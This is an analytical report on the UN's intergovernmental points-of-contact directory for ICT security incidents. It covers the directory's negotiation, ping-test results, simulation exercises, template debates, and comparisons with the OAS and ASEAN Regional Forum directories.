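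After July 2023, states turned to debating what else the directory might be used for. Dominioni reports concerns about connecting it to platforms for real-time information sharing and to mechanisms for settling disputes, and objections to using it to pass political judgement on other states' actions. Those cited as raising these concerns include Russia, Thailand, the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. Russia and the United Kingdom rarely agree on cyber questions, but each has reason to fear a procedure in which the other's allies assess its conduct.

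The proposals addressed real gaps. Malicious software can spread to dozens of countries while two duty officers are exchanging emails, and a shared platform could warn all those countries at once. But a live feed of incidents would also reveal each participating government's weaknesses to the others, and someone would have to store the confidential data that Annex A keeps off the UN's website. Dispute settlement would help when B denies everything and A does not believe it, since the rules offer only a call to more senior officials. But it would require evidence that intelligence services seldom release, and contacts might say less if they expected their words to appear in a case file.

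### Agreement in steps

Annex A says that improvements to the directory will proceed in an "incremental and step-by-step manner". States had negotiated the directory in the same way. In 2022 they agreed that there should be a directory, but not how it would work. In 2023 they wrote the basic rules and listed subjects for later, including communication templates and the handling of confidential information. In their third annual report, in 2024, they endorsed the step-by-step approach by name and asked the Secretariat to develop a template.

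Dominioni argues that this made compromise possible, because practical details were easier to accept as parts of the directory than as separate measures. Ping tests and exercises had little support in the first year of talks, but gained it once states saw them as ways to keep an agreed list working. A government could also accept the first step while opposing the third. Russia could keep its ideas about attribution in 2023 without Britain having to accept them.

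The rules leave the hardest questions open. They do not say what a requesting state can do if it gets no answer, or how many times it may ask. They also provide no secure channel, so two states without one must arrange it during an incident. Each addition to the rules needs a new consensus, which is harder to reach when the existing text already suits the states that want to do little. By 2025 several delegations, including France, Ukraine and South Africa, were warning that new measures would distract from the eight already on the UN's list. Their concern about the length of the list was reasonable, but it did not address the gaps in the first measure, the directory.

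### Transfer to the Global Mechanism

The working group's mandate ended in 2025, so the directory needed a new parent body. The group's final report, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (United Nations, 2025, A/80/257), moved it to the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on ICT security, but the move did not fill the gaps in Annex A. According to Dominioni's summary, the report calls for regular ping tests and simulation exercises, notes that the directory could support confidence-building measures in general, and keeps the voluntary, step-by-step approach. The General Assembly endorsed the report in resolution 80/16, which set 2026 as the Global Mechanism's starting date.

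The Mechanism held its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador. The Russian delegate said 125 states had joined the directory by then. Dozens of delegations spoke about confidence-building measures on 22 and 23 July, and nearly all that mentioned the directory praised it. Neither the United States nor China spoke on this item.

Delegates disagreed most sharply about what counts as an answer. Russia's delegate complained that some governments "simply ignore our requests for political reasons", and said the same governments accuse others without proof. Later that morning, Germany's delegate described repeatedly receiving identical messages from "a certain state". Germany's cybersecurity agency had confirmed receipt and recommended involving a second authority that could deal with the substance, but the same request kept arriving.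 He called this neither responsible nor sincere use of the directory.

Neither delegate named the other's country, and they may have been talking about different exchanges. Germany did not name the sender, which is consistent with the confidentiality rule. If the German account is accurate, Germany's agency followed the optional script by acknowledging the message and pointing to the right office. The sender broke no rule either, because Annex A does not limit repeated requests. A government that wants server records can see a polite referral as a refusal, and the rules give neither side a way to show that the other is wrong.

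Several states asked for an understanding on fair use of the directory. South Korea warned against misuse, and Australia said that requests should be proportionate and not overwhelm national contacts. The Pacific island states had a practical reason to agree. Kiribati pointed out that every message takes time from the small team that defends its networks, and in Nauru the same few officials often handle cybersecurity, diplomacy and digital policy. A shared standard would protect such teams, but it would also give an unwilling government a new excuse not to respond, since the recipient would judge whether a request was proportionate.

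Vanuatu asked for guidance on which channel to use for what. The same few officials there often have to run the UN directory, regional arrangements, links between CERTs and the 24-hour network under the UN's cybercrime convention. *EU Statement* (2026) gives the directory a modest role, as a tool for states that have no other means of contact. Germany and the Netherlands also said that it should not replace channels that already work. That makes sense for governments with many other contacts, but if they rarely use the directory, their officials will have little practice with it when a call comes from a country they don't know.

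Russia's position on the test results was close to that of the Dominican Republic, which belongs to the cross-regional group that Germany helps to lead. Russia wanted UNODA to tell states the results so that they could deal with "dead contacts". The Dominican delegate wanted response figures shared because they would show how committed each participant was. He added that being listed does not mean a contact can respond at any hour of the year. Annex A neither requires nor forbids such reporting, so UNODA would probably want the states' approval before naming those that failed to reply.

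Delegations also differed on how soon to add rules. Russia wanted a standard template first, and asked for a separate agenda item or a special group on the directory, working by consensus. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account from a Russian association, reports that the Russian delegation particularly emphasized both improving the directory and legally binding agreements on information security. Emphasizing both may make other governments wary of even useful Russian proposals. Singapore preferred to let states use the directory flexibly before writing more standards and procedures. The European Union was open to changes based on experience, and supported including the directory in a planned UN portal for cooperation on ICT security.

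In the closing summary, López urged the remaining states to name contacts and take part in the checks, but did not take up the Russian request for a separate item. The Mechanism's two thematic groups were due to meet in December 2026. According to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, one group deals with threats to critical infrastructure and the other with the basic capacities that states need to protect it. Both can discuss the directory, and Argentina's delegate expected them to send recommendations to the plenary, which next meets in 2027.

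## The UN ping tests and simulation exercise

UNODA began collecting contacts for the directory on 8 January 2024, and by July 2026 almost two-thirds of UN members had supplied at least one. It tested the directory in December 2024, and 64% of the contacts answered within two days. In March 2025 it helped run a first simulation exercise and circulated an example message template. There is little public evidence that governments have used the directory outside tests and exercises, and most of that evidence comes from complaints.

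### Who has joined

The directory opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). The next two figures in the table come from Digital Watch's unofficial transcript of a UNODA official's briefing to the working group on 19 February 2025. UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025), a notice for an event in New York, gives the October 2025 figure. The Russian delegate gave the latest figure in July 2026.

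| Date | States with a contact | Share of the 193 UN members | Individual contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May 2024 | 92 | 48% | Not given |
| 10 December 2024 | 112 | 58% | 281 |
| 19 February 2025 | 116 | 60% | Just under 300 |
| October 2025 | More than 120 | At least 63% | Not given |
| July 2026 | 125 | 65% | Not given |

Most of these states joined in the first four months. Another 20 followed in the seven months to December 2024, but only 13 in the nineteen months after that. The OSCE's list also covered about 60% of its states two years after the decision that created it, and it reached 56 of 57 by 2020. UNODA will probably find that harder to match, because UN members have made no commitment to name a contact and some of the states still missing from the directory have very few officials to choose from.

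The list of members is not public, so regional gaps become known only when governments disclose their own status. In July 2026, Kiribati and Nauru told the Global Mechanism that they had not yet completed their registration, according to the United Nations transcript. Tonga, speaking for the Pacific Islands Forum, asked for continued support for states in that position. The next day, Tonga added that it was still working to make its own participation complete and current. Kiribati and Nauru are only two of the 68 missing states, and the statements do not show which other regions have gaps.

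UNIDIR's *Global intergovernmental points of contact directory* (2025), the notice for a February 2025 event, suggests that states missing from the directory may lack awareness or capacity. That fits an administration as small as Nauru's, but it may not fit every absent state. A government could also stay out because it expects unwelcome requests, and it would have little reason to say so.

A government that stays out of the directory may also be unable to see other states' entries, though Annex A does not settle this. According to UNODA's disarmament yearbook for 2024, states take part by nominating contacts, who then receive access to the portal. If UNODA gives logins only to nominated contacts, the 68 missing governments can neither receive a call through the directory nor look up anyone else's number. Nauru's delegate said that a small state's response to a serious incident begins with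 the question "who do we call?", but Nauru has not registered and may be unable to use the directory to find out.

Russia has funded some of the efforts to recruit more members, including both UNIDIR events. An official from Russia's national incident response centre was on the February 2025 panel, alongside the working group's chair and the head of Mauritius's CERT. In July 2026, Russia's delegate thanked UNIDIR for a series of seminars in 2025, held with Russian support, that explained the directory to developing countries. The directory grew by nine states between February 2025 and July 2026, so either the seminars persuaded few governments or those that haven't joined need more than an explanation.

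### How UNODA runs a ping test

UNODA sends its test email to every diplomatic and technical contact from an address it uses only for the directory. After the deadline, it sends a note verbale, a formal diplomatic note, to the New York mission of each state whose contacts did not answer. The note reports the outcome and prompts the state to correct its entry. The UNODA official told the working group that these notes were not meant to censure anyone.

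Writing to the mission makes sense because no one has answered at the address in the directory. The mission then has to find the responsible agency at home and get a new contact's name from it. In her briefing, the official did not say how many entries states had corrected after receiving a note.

The deadline in the December 2024 test was 48 hours, as Annex A requires. Dominioni's figure of 24 hours refers to the email for the first test, in June 2024. UNODA may have set a shorter deadline for that test, or it may have asked for an answer within 24 hours but accepted answers for up to 48.

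Digital Watch reported the planned date of the first test, 10 June, when the directory opened a month earlier, so contacts had plenty of warning. The second test came exactly six months later, on 10 December, and an attentive official could have guessed the date. UNODA said in February 2025 that it would not announce the exact timing of future tests, to imitate real communication. This should make the results more informative, though response rates will probably be lower.

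Spam filters also complicate the tests. The official apologised for UNODA's long and complicated sending address and asked contacts to save it so that the tests would not go to junk mail. This is sensible, because a filtered email makes a working contact look unresponsive, but it also makes the test easier than a real incident. In the power-company case, the duty officer in A would be writing at two in the morning from an address that B's contact had never seen, with technical data in the message. A filter that lets UNODA's email through could well block hers.

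The test covers only email, so a contact can pass it even if the telephone number in the entry is wrong. An officer trying to reach the contact would probably telephone first.

### What happened in December 2024

At the February 2025 meeting, UNODA reported the results of the second test by contact and by state. It gave the date of the June test but no figures for it, so the briefing does not show whether contacts had become more responsive.

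| Result of the test of 10 December 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts who replied within 48 hours | 179 of 281 contacts | 64% |
| Contacts who replied late | 22 of 281 contacts | 8% |
| Contacts who did not reply | 67 of 281 contacts | 24% |
| Contacts missing from the breakdown | 13 of 281 contacts | 5% |
| States where every contact replied | 46 of 112 listed states | 41% |
| States where some contacts replied | 46 of 112 listed states | 41% |
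| States where no contact replied | 20 of 112 listed states | 18% |

The first three rows add up to 268, which leaves 13 contacts unexplained. Their emails may have bounced, since UNODA gave no separate count of failed addresses. Alternatively, the official may have misspoken, or the transcript may have a number wrong. Leaving the 13 out would raise the share of timely replies only to 67%.

When UNODA emailed the contacts in December 2024, at least one replied in 92 of the 112 listed states, or 82%. Those 92 states make up 48% of all UN members.

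Judging by the test, if the officer in A had written to a single contact picked at random from the December list, she would have had a 64% chance of an answer within two days. Writing to everyone B had listed would have improved her chances considerably, because in 46 states one contact answered while another did not. UNODA did not publish separate rates for technical and diplomatic contacts, so she could not tell which was more likely to answer.

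Each of the 20 silent states had at least one contact who did not reply, as did each of the 46 states with a partial response, so there were at least 66 silent contacts. UNODA counted 67. If it treated late replies as replies when it sorted the states, and none of the 13 unexplained contacts was silent, at least 19 of the 20 silent states had only one contact on the list. If all 13 were silent too, the minimum falls to six. If UNODA treated late replies as failures, these figures can't show how many silent states had only one contact. On the more likely readings, then, some of the silent states were relying on one person or one mailbox. Naming a second contact would be an easy remedy.

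UNODA's official pointed out that 10 December was close to the Christmas holidays, but this explains little, because the date was a Tuesday two weeks before Christmas. The working group had finished a five-day session in New York the previous Friday, so foreign ministries should still have had cyber diplomacy in mind. The list was also new, with no entry more than eleven months old, so staff turnover had had little time to make it outdated. Spam filters, confusion about the role and neglect are more likely causes, although UNODA gave no breakdown.

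Gafoor, the working group's chair, told delegates that the response was "good but can be better". Digital Watch called the test successful in its summary of the meeting. The test did help maintain the directory, because it gave UNODA a list of entries to fix, but the response suggested poor readiness. More than a third of the contacts did not acknowledge a single email within two days, even though they had taken on the job within the past year.

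In the OSCE's first check in 2016, an estimated 94% of listed states responded, compared with 82% at the UN. The figures are only roughly comparable because the OSCE set no deadline and UNODA did not say whether its count of states included late replies. The OSCE also had far fewer contacts to track, in a region where most governments have had cyber agencies for years.

On a six-month schedule, three more tests would have been due between June 2025 and June 2026. Singapore told the July 2026 plenary that it had taken part in the ping tests and would continue to do so, and Russia thanked UNODA for its "regular tests". Neither gave results. Russia's request that UNODA share the results suggests that governments did not routinely learn which others had failed to answer.

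### The exercise of March 2025

Unlike a ping test, the simulation exercise involved contacts writing to each other. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security Cross sectional analysis conclusions* (2026) cites a notice about the exercise that UNODA issued on 18 November 2024. Formal invitations followed on 23 January. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states* described a hybrid event, but by February UNODA had decided to hold it online. Gafoor convened the exercise as chair. UNODA ran it with UNIDIR and the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and all three supplied facilitators.

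According to the plan UNODA presented in February, the three-hour exercise ran four times so that officials could join at a reasonable hour. Of the sessions on 10, 11, 17 and 18 March, two were for the Americas, Europe and Africa, and two were for Asia and the Pacific. Each state could send up to two contacts, and each contact attended one session.

Participants played either a diplomatic or a technical contact, and anyone who held both jobs at home had to choose one for the day. The organisers presented a fictional ICT incident, and participants contacted each other to collect information about it, as they would through the directory. The choice probably gave officials who do both jobs in small administrations useful practice in telling which questions belong to which role.

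States that had not named a contact could also take part in the exercise, as long as their officials picked a role. This helped with recruitment, because a government could see what the job involved before naming a contact. It also made attendance a poor measure of how many listed contacts were active.

A global directory is most valuable to countries that share no regional list, such as one in South America and one in South-East Asia. Under UNODA's timetable, officials from those two regions would normally have attended different sessions and never practised with each other. They would also have missed one of the main difficulties of such a call, that one side's working day is the other's night. A longer exercise, in which a message waited for the recipient's office to open, would have been closer to a real incident, but it would have taken up days of an official's time.

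The organisers held the exercise only in English, and UNODA apologised for this, citing logistical and financial limits. Contacts who work in French or Arabic therefore had to practise in a foreign language, as they might in a real incident, or stay away. Participants did not have to deal with a message they could not read.

UNODA said in advance that it expected many lessons from a first attempt. At the July 2026 plenary, according to the United Nations transcript, some governments suggested what later exercises should include. Côte d'Ivoire proposed bringing in national incident response teams and other authorities alongside the contacts. In the power-company case, that would test whether B's contact can get the agency with authority over the hosting company to act, which an exercise among contacts alone cannot do. The Netherlands wanted exercises to cover cooperation with private companies.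 Vanuatu asked for regular communications exercises and for training that continues when staff change, a reasonable concern in a country where one departure can remove much of the government's experience.

Progress since then has been slow, although the working group's final report called for regular exercises. In July 2026, Canada welcomed the UN Secretariat's 26 June information session on the directory and supported a "second simulation exercise" in the autumn. Canada's wording implies that no other exercise had taken place in the sixteen months since the first. In that time, many contacts will have started and left the job without taking part in one.

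Some officials have had more thorough training elsewhere. UNODA reports that 47 people attended two sessions of the United Nations–Singapore Cyber Fellowship in 2024. They spent a week with officials from other countries and finished by practising their communications in a simulated ICT crisis. The fellowship is closer to the OSCE's study visits than to a three-hour online exercise, but it reaches only a few dozen officials a year, and they need not be contacts in the directory. Russia reminded the July 2026 plenary that the working group's final report had also envisaged in-person meetings of the contacts, and said it planned to let contacts practise working together under its own training initiative.

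### The message template

In the same month as the exercise, UNODA shared an example of the message template that states had requested in 2024. CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report* (2025) lists the "Template for Communication" among the group's tangible outcomes, but Dominioni lists agreement on a standard template as a question left to the Global Mechanism. Both descriptions are fair because UNODA has produced an example, but states have not agreed to adopt it.

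Russia's delegate said in July 2026 that UNODA had presented its ideas the year before, but that the working group did not discuss them properly because it was busy approving its final report. He accepted the draft as a basis for messages between diplomatic contacts, but argued that technical contacts need a form with precise technical data, and said that Russia had drafts ready.

Russia's criticism has some merit. A form that records who is writing, what has happened and what the government wants to know is useful to a diplomat in A, but B's technical team cannot start work until it has the addresses of the servers, the exact times of the commands with the time zone, and a clear statement of which records A wants preserved. If the form has no place for these details, an inexperienced officer may leave them out, and the two teams will lose hours asking each other for them.

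Thailand called UNODA's example useful but wanted it to include urgency and confidentiality. The request for urgency is odd because the optional script in the 2023 rules already has the sender say how urgent the matter is. Either the example left urgency out or Thailand thought it should be more prominent. A confidentiality marking would help by telling B's contact whether he may forward A's message to the private company that owns the servers.

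Other governments, including Singapore, worried about too much procedure. Côte d'Ivoire supported voluntary templates as long as they were easy to use and did not slow down exchanges in an emergency. Dominioni reports that proposals for mandatory templates failed to win wide support in the working group, and he places them among the measures that states found intrusive, along with disclosure of cyber capabilities and a council to attribute attacks.

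A government might resist even a modest form because, once a standard exists, a recipient can reject a message as incomplete, and a sender can complain that the recipient left boxes unanswered. A ready-made form also makes it easy to send the same request repeatedly, which Germany said was happening to it. But fixed fields would help two officers who share no language, because each could read the labels in translation and would have to work out only the entries. A voluntary template would keep most of that benefit, and the officer in A could still telephone first and fill in the form afterwards.

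### Real use

At the July 2026 plenary, Russia and Germany complained about ignored requests and repeated ones. These complaints are the most direct evidence that governments send real requests through the directory. Neither delegate described an incident that the two sides had resolved, but their accounts show that messages reached working officials and that at least one state acknowledged them.

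Russia also complained about the quality of the entries. Its delegate said that some states had listed organisations or individuals without the authority for technical cooperation instead of their national response teams. He said these entries could not ensure that a technical contact was always available, which caused problems in processing requests. Russia has an interest in blaming the recipients, but the complaint is plausible because UNODA does not have to vet nominees and a ping test would not expose unsuitable ones.

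At the same meeting, South Africa encouraged states to share examples of help they had received through the directory during an incident. Governments may have such examples but keep them private because of the confidentiality rule, and UNODA cannot count messages that do not pass through its website. Argentina's delegate thought tests were not enough, and said the directory would succeed only if states became confident enough to use it when needed.

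When governments described successful cooperation in July 2026, they often credited older relationships. Tonga's delegate said that after a 2025 attack on the country's health system, established ties with partners brought rapid assistance and, later, a joint public attribution with Australia and New Zealand. Canada said its incident response team had coordinated information sharing with the Mexican and US teams for the football World Cup the three countries hosted. Neither Tonga nor Canada said the directory had played a part.

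Technical teams also have their own large network. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which is more than 35 years old, told the plenary that it had 874 member teams in 118 countries, almost as many countries as the UN directory covers. Its members include company and university teams as well as national CERTs. According to FIRST, responders routinely exchange intelligence and coordinate their defences during incidents, often through informal channels. An analyst who already knows someone in the other country's CERT therefore has little reason to use the UN directory.

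Light use of the directory therefore does not prove that it has failed. The directory matters most when two states barely know or distrust each other. The clearest public example is Russia's requests to governments that accuse it of cyberattacks.

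## Diplomatic and technical contacts

In the exchange that Germany complained about in July 2026, its cybersecurity agency referred the sender to a second authority. Any government has several offices that deal with ICT incidents, and each can answer only some of the questions. Most directories try to solve this by distinguishing diplomatic from technical contacts, but they define the two differently.

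### What each contact can do

In the power-company case, B's technical contact can trace the servers to a hosting company, ask it to preserve the records and, if B's law allows, have the machines disconnected. He can also send A indicators of compromise, which are traces of the attack such as the addresses the attackers used or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A's analysts can then search the networks of other power companies for the same traces.

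B's technical contact usually cannot speak for B's government. If A's duty officer asks whether B's intelligence service is behind the attack, the technical contact probably won't know, and a denial would not commit the government. B's diplomatic contact can pass on an official assurance that the government had no part in the attack and will act against anyone running it from B's territory. The assurance proves nothing, but a government caught giving a false one will have trouble being believed next time. The diplomats can also discuss matters that no technician would raise, such as whether both sides will keep their troops away from the disputed border during the investigation.

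However, B's diplomatic contact knows only what technical staff have told her about the servers, and she may not notice a mistake in it. She is also less likely than a technical contact to be at work when a message arrives. Many incident response teams have someone on call at night, whereas a foreign ministry's cyber desk may consist of two people who go home at six. If A sends both messages at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the technical one has a fair chance of reaching somebody, but the diplomatic one may have to wait.

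In March 2022, UN member states discussed a directory of contacts at technical, policy and diplomatic levels. Malaysia suggested adding police, and Russia and South Korea stressed that contacts should have authority at the national level, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG 2021-2025* (2022). A technical contact needs the authority to make a hosting company act, or at least a quick way to reach an agency that has it. A diplomatic contact needs access to the people who decide what the government will say.

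### One entry or two

The main reason to list diplomatic and technical contacts separately is to protect trust between technicians. CERTs in different countries share what they find because each expects the others to use it for defence. If state B's CERT sends its log files to state A, and A's foreign ministry quotes them a week later in a public accusation against B, B's technicians will hesitate to share anything again. Teams in other countries may become more careful too. With separate entries, B's CERT can answer questions about servers while B's foreign ministry handles accusations.

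In 2022, Russia wanted politically neutral contacts, but it also wanted them to exchange the technical data that states would need to jointly determine the source of an attack and avoid false flags. These aims are hard to reconcile, because a technical team that helps establish which government was responsible becomes involved in the political dispute, however careful its work. Russia's delegate later said, in the March 2024 session transcribed by Digital Watch, that Russia had named its foreign ministry as its diplomatic contact in the UN directory and its national CERT as its technical contact. A government that suspects Russia of an attack may not regard either as neutral, since both belong to the Russian state.

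Keeping the two kinds of contact too far apart can also be risky, because other governments can misread technical facts that arrive without political context. Suppose B's CERT, eager to help, has the servers disconnected within the hour. The attack stops, but A's analysts can no longer watch the attackers, and A's ministers, in the middle of a border dispute, may suspect B of destroying evidence. A call between the two foreign ministries could have prepared the ministers for the disconnection. UN experts had linked technical and political contacts by 2013. *Overview Of Existing Confidence Building Measures As Applied To Cyberspace* (Ciglic and Ott, 2020) lists their recommendation that national CERTs exchange information "to support dialogue at political and policy levels".

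With a single entry in the directory, the duty officer in A doesn't have to choose whom to call when she may not know whether she is dealing with a crime, a technical fault or an act of state. A single entry also suits countries that have concentrated the work in one place. Ghana's delegate told the UN in March 2024 that the president had put a minister in charge of cybersecurity and appointed a national adviser. The small secretariat they started with has grown into an authority that regulates the field, can arrange cooperation between CERTs and takes part in international forums. A caller could plausibly get both diplomatic and technical answers through one telephone number there.

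The drawback of listing a single office is that all contact depends on it. If that office is in a foreign ministry, a technical request sent at the weekend may wait until Monday. If it is in a cyber agency, a diplomat may have to explain a border dispute to an engineer. When the only listed person leaves, other states in practice can no longer reach that state through the directory.

Russia's two-level plan, as PIR Center described it, would have every state name both a diplomatic and a technical contact. That would guarantee every caller a counterpart and let UNODA test both contacts. But a state with only three officials working on cyber issues would probably either stay out of the directory or list the same person twice. UN members settled on "where possible, both", which is sensible for a small state like Nauru but rather lenient toward large governments that already have a CERT and a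 cyber desk in the foreign ministry.

### The handover inside a government

Listing both a diplomatic and a technical contact is useful only if the two talk to each other. Dominioni (UNIDIR, 2023) recommended spelling out a contact's domestic duties so that governments know where to place the role and what it needs. Neither CBM 8 nor Annex A prescribes the steps between receiving a message and answering it.

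B might respond as follows. The technical duty officer acknowledges A's message at once, which he has standing permission to do because an acknowledgement concedes nothing. He looks up the servers and considers whether the incident could have political consequences. A blackout in a country that has a border dispute with B could, so he telephones the foreign ministry's duty desk before he sends anything more. An officer there wakes the diplomatic contact, who informs the officials responsible for relations with A. The head of the cyber agency, probably with a lawyer, decides whether a private company's records may leave the country. A minister, or someone acting for the minister, approves any statement that B was not involved.

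Each approval takes time, and governments can save much of it by deciding in advance who may release what information. If B's duty officer needs a minister's permission even to acknowledge a message, A will hear nothing all night and may draw the wrong conclusion. But an officer who can send anything may hand over records that B's courts would have protected, or speculate in writing about who was responsible for the incident.

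A's government also has to coordinate its messages. If its CERT politely asks B to preserve records while its ambassador delivers a protest, B receives two messages that imply different views of what happened. B's officials will probably believe the protest and bring in lawyers.

The duty officer also has to judge which incidents are serious enough to bring in the diplomats. UN experts suggested in 2015 that states classify incidents by size and seriousness. In 2022 the members of the Organization of American States (OAS) agreed in CBM 11 to develop and share scales for doing so. Pleil reports that the United States presented its own scoring system and that members began discussing a common one, but that implementation had not started. Ghana wanted UN members to set out the circumstances in which a state should contact its counterparts at all. Without an agreed scale, B's duty officer may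 treat an incident as routine when A's prime minister is already dealing with it.

The handover is hardest when a state has listed only one kind of contact. If B has only a technical entry, A's diplomat can go through the embassy or ask B's engineer to pass on a question about B's intentions. The engineer may not know whom to give it to, or may prefer not to get involved. If B has only a diplomatic entry, A's CERT sends the addresses and times it collected to a diplomat who cannot use them and has to find the right agency before anyone starts work.

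States can often work around a missing diplomatic or technical contact, because most pairs of states have embassies and many national CERTs know each other through FIRST. A missing entry therefore does the most harm between states that have few other links.

Exercises could reveal a weak handover between diplomatic and technical contacts before an incident does. An early working paper suggested holding a first tabletop exercise for diplomatic contacts and adding technical contacts in a second, according to Digital Watch's *Working paper puts forth initial proposals*. Starting with the smaller group makes sense, but diplomats who rehearse alone will not learn how long it takes to get facts from their own CERT.

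### The Organization of American States

The OAS directory contains only policy-level contacts. Under CBM 2, adopted in 2018, each state is to name a contact "at the political level" for talks about what cyber threats mean for the hemisphere. Under CBM 3, adopted in 2019, states that don't already have contacts "in the Ministries of Foreign Affairs" are to designate them to help with cooperation and international dialogue on cybersecurity.

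The second measure was necessary because governments in the region had tended to treat cybersecurity as a technical subject. Pleil writes that they often saw foreign ministries as secondary or even unnecessary. The OAS contacts are meant to complement the work of police and CSIRTs, and the region's CSIRTs have their own network.

By 2025 the directory had 84 contacts, 22 of them in foreign ministries. Pleil describes this as near-universal engagement, but the figures count people, not states. The 35 members average 2.4 contacts each, but several could have none. At most 22 members can have a contact in their foreign ministry, so at least 13, presumably including Cuba, have none there. In the others, a foreign diplomat with a question about an incident would have to start with a policy official in another part of the government, if the state has listed one.

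The OAS procedure for a first call resembles the UN's optional script, but the caller also says that she is invoking CBM 2. The OAS members agreed that such a call is not an accusation but does show that the caller's government considers the incident potentially relevant to its national security. A call through the directory is therefore a mild political signal, and a technician with a routine question would do better to use the response teams' network.

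The procedure also outlines the handover. The contact who receives the call should consult cyber officials elsewhere in the government, or private companies, to prepare an answer. Governments that have no standing group for this should consider creating one, so that officials know whom to ask. This is sound advice for a directory without technical contacts, because every factual question has to go to another office.

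The secretariat of the OAS counter-terrorism committee runs the directory on a web portal that opened in 2021, and only nominated contacts can log in. An entry gives the contact's name, position, institution, email address and category. Pleil's list does not include a telephone number, although the procedure is to "call or email". If the portal has no numbers, a caller at night would have to rely on email or find a number elsewhere.

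The secretariat held a tabletop exercise in 2019 and sends regular ping tests, for which Pleil reports "consistently high response rates". She cites a 2023 paper by Colombia but gives no percentage, deadline or date. Even a 100% response rate would not show how quickly policy officials can get an answer from a response team.

There is also little evidence of real use. Pleil cites the 2022 Conti ransomware campaign, in which a criminal group badly disrupted Costa Rica's government, as a notable example. In a later joint paper, seven Latin American and Caribbean governments said the campaign had "marked a turning point for regional cybersecurity collaboration". But the published account describes no particular call between contacts, so the attack may have shown why such calls matter even if none were made through the directory. Chile gave more detail about its own experience, reporting that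 contacts had requested information on cyberattacks, answered queries from other states and coordinated positions in international talks.

### The ASEAN Regional Forum

The ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) is a security dialogue built around the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Its 27 participants include the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan and both Koreas. Several are rivals, so a working directory would be more valuable here than among close allies, but harder to agree on.

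The forum's 2015 work plan on ICT security only proposed that participants consider establishing "senior policy Point of Contacts" to allow "real time communication" about incidents "of potential regional security significance". Malaysia and Australia tried out the idea in a workshop and a tabletop simulation, then proposed a broader directory in 2018. All ARF measures need consensus at several levels, up to the foreign ministers, and Pleil writes that reaching it was neither quick nor simple.

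The resulting ARF directory lets each state list either a single coordinating contact or several contacts at different levels. These can be diplomatic or technical, or come from law enforcement or a ministry that coordinates national security. Each state knows its own administration best, but the variation makes the directory harder to use for callers, who may find four names for one country and one for its neighbour.

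The forum's entries also show each contact's seniority, and callers are to approach senior officials only when an incident matters for regional security. This spares senior officials routine requests, but somebody in A has to decide whether the blackout is important enough, probably before anyone knows what caused it. Entries also list the languages contacts speak and when they are available, so the duty officer can see whether anyone is likely to answer at night and which language to try.

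About half of the forum's participants had named contacts by 2020, and 20 states, or roughly three-quarters, had done so by 2024. Pleil does not list the 20 states, and readers cannot tell from the total alone whether the pairs most likely to misread each other, such as the two Koreas, can reach each other through the directory.

The ARF has no live website for its directory. Malaysia and Australia's concept paper provides for a digital list, which the forum's study group on confidence-building measures checks, updates and resends at each of its twice-yearly meetings. Everyone therefore has a copy they can use even when a portal is down, but old copies remain in circulation and a correction may take months to arrive.

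Malaysia and Australia also carry out periodic ping tests. Neither appears to have published a response rate. At a 2024 meeting, the forum announced that future tests would include senior officials, which suggests that earlier tests had not covered all of them. Senior officials are the contacts intended under the 2015 plan, and A's government would want to reach them first in a serious crisis. The contacts held their first dedicated meeting also in 2024.

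The ARF's 2019 procedure for inquiries includes a step in which both governments name the agency that will handle the incident from then on. The UN's script also has this step, but the OAS version does not. It lets a diplomat who receives a technical request pass it to the CERT while ensuring that the other government knows which office to write to. Germany's agency seems to have attempted roughly this kind of handoff.

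Singapore and the European Union proposed a further mechanism for attacks on critical infrastructure, such as state A's power grid. If A suspects that state B is involved, it sends a notification through the directory without assigning blame. B should acknowledge it, ideally within 48 hours, and say when a full reply will follow. The two governments can then consult through diplomatic channels, with a mediator if both want one, and an unresolved case can go to the UN Security Council. Using the directory contacts before involving diplomats gives technical staff time to collect facts. Pleil found no record of anyone using the mechanism.

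The table compares the two directories, using the figures in Pleil.

| | OAS | ASEAN Regional Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | CBM 2 (2018) and CBM 3 (2019) | Work plan of 2015, concept paper of 2018 |
| States with a contact | Not given; 84 contacts in 2025 | 20 of 27 participants in 2024 |
| Kinds of contact | Policy level only, with 22 of the 84 in foreign ministries | One coordinating contact, or several, including diplomatic and technical |
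| Form | Web portal for nominated contacts | Digital list, sent out again at each study group meeting |
| Ping tests | Regular; "consistently high" response, no figure | Periodic; no results given |

### The capacities that contacts need

UN members expected some governments to struggle with these roles. In Annex A, they asked the Secretariat to collect states' views on the capacities the directory requires and to prepare a background paper by June 2024. UNODA asked states for their views on 7 February 2024. The paper (A/AC.292/2024/3) was to reflect those views, identify the capacities contacts need to take part effectively, and propose ways to build them, such as training designed for the people states had named.

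Only 17 of the 193 UN members had replied to the survey by May, even though UNODA had extended the deadline by five days. Digital Watch lists them as Argentina, Canada, Colombia, Cuba, France, India, Japan, Jordan, Mexico, Pakistan, the Philippines, Qatar, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Sudan and Switzerland. Sudan was the only African country to reply, and no Pacific island state did. Singapore and Qatar are small but rich. The governments with the fewest officials therefore replied least, probably in part because the same few people who would serve as contacts would have to write the submission.

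UNODA's preliminary overview of the replies made four main recommendations: states should strengthen coordination within their own governments, keep the directory accurate, give contacts continuous opportunities to build their skills, and encourage exchanges between existing directories and networks. The recommendation on coordination concerns the handover between technicians and diplomats. Training individual contacts will not fix this handover, because someone in the government has to write down who calls whom and the agencies involved have to accept it.

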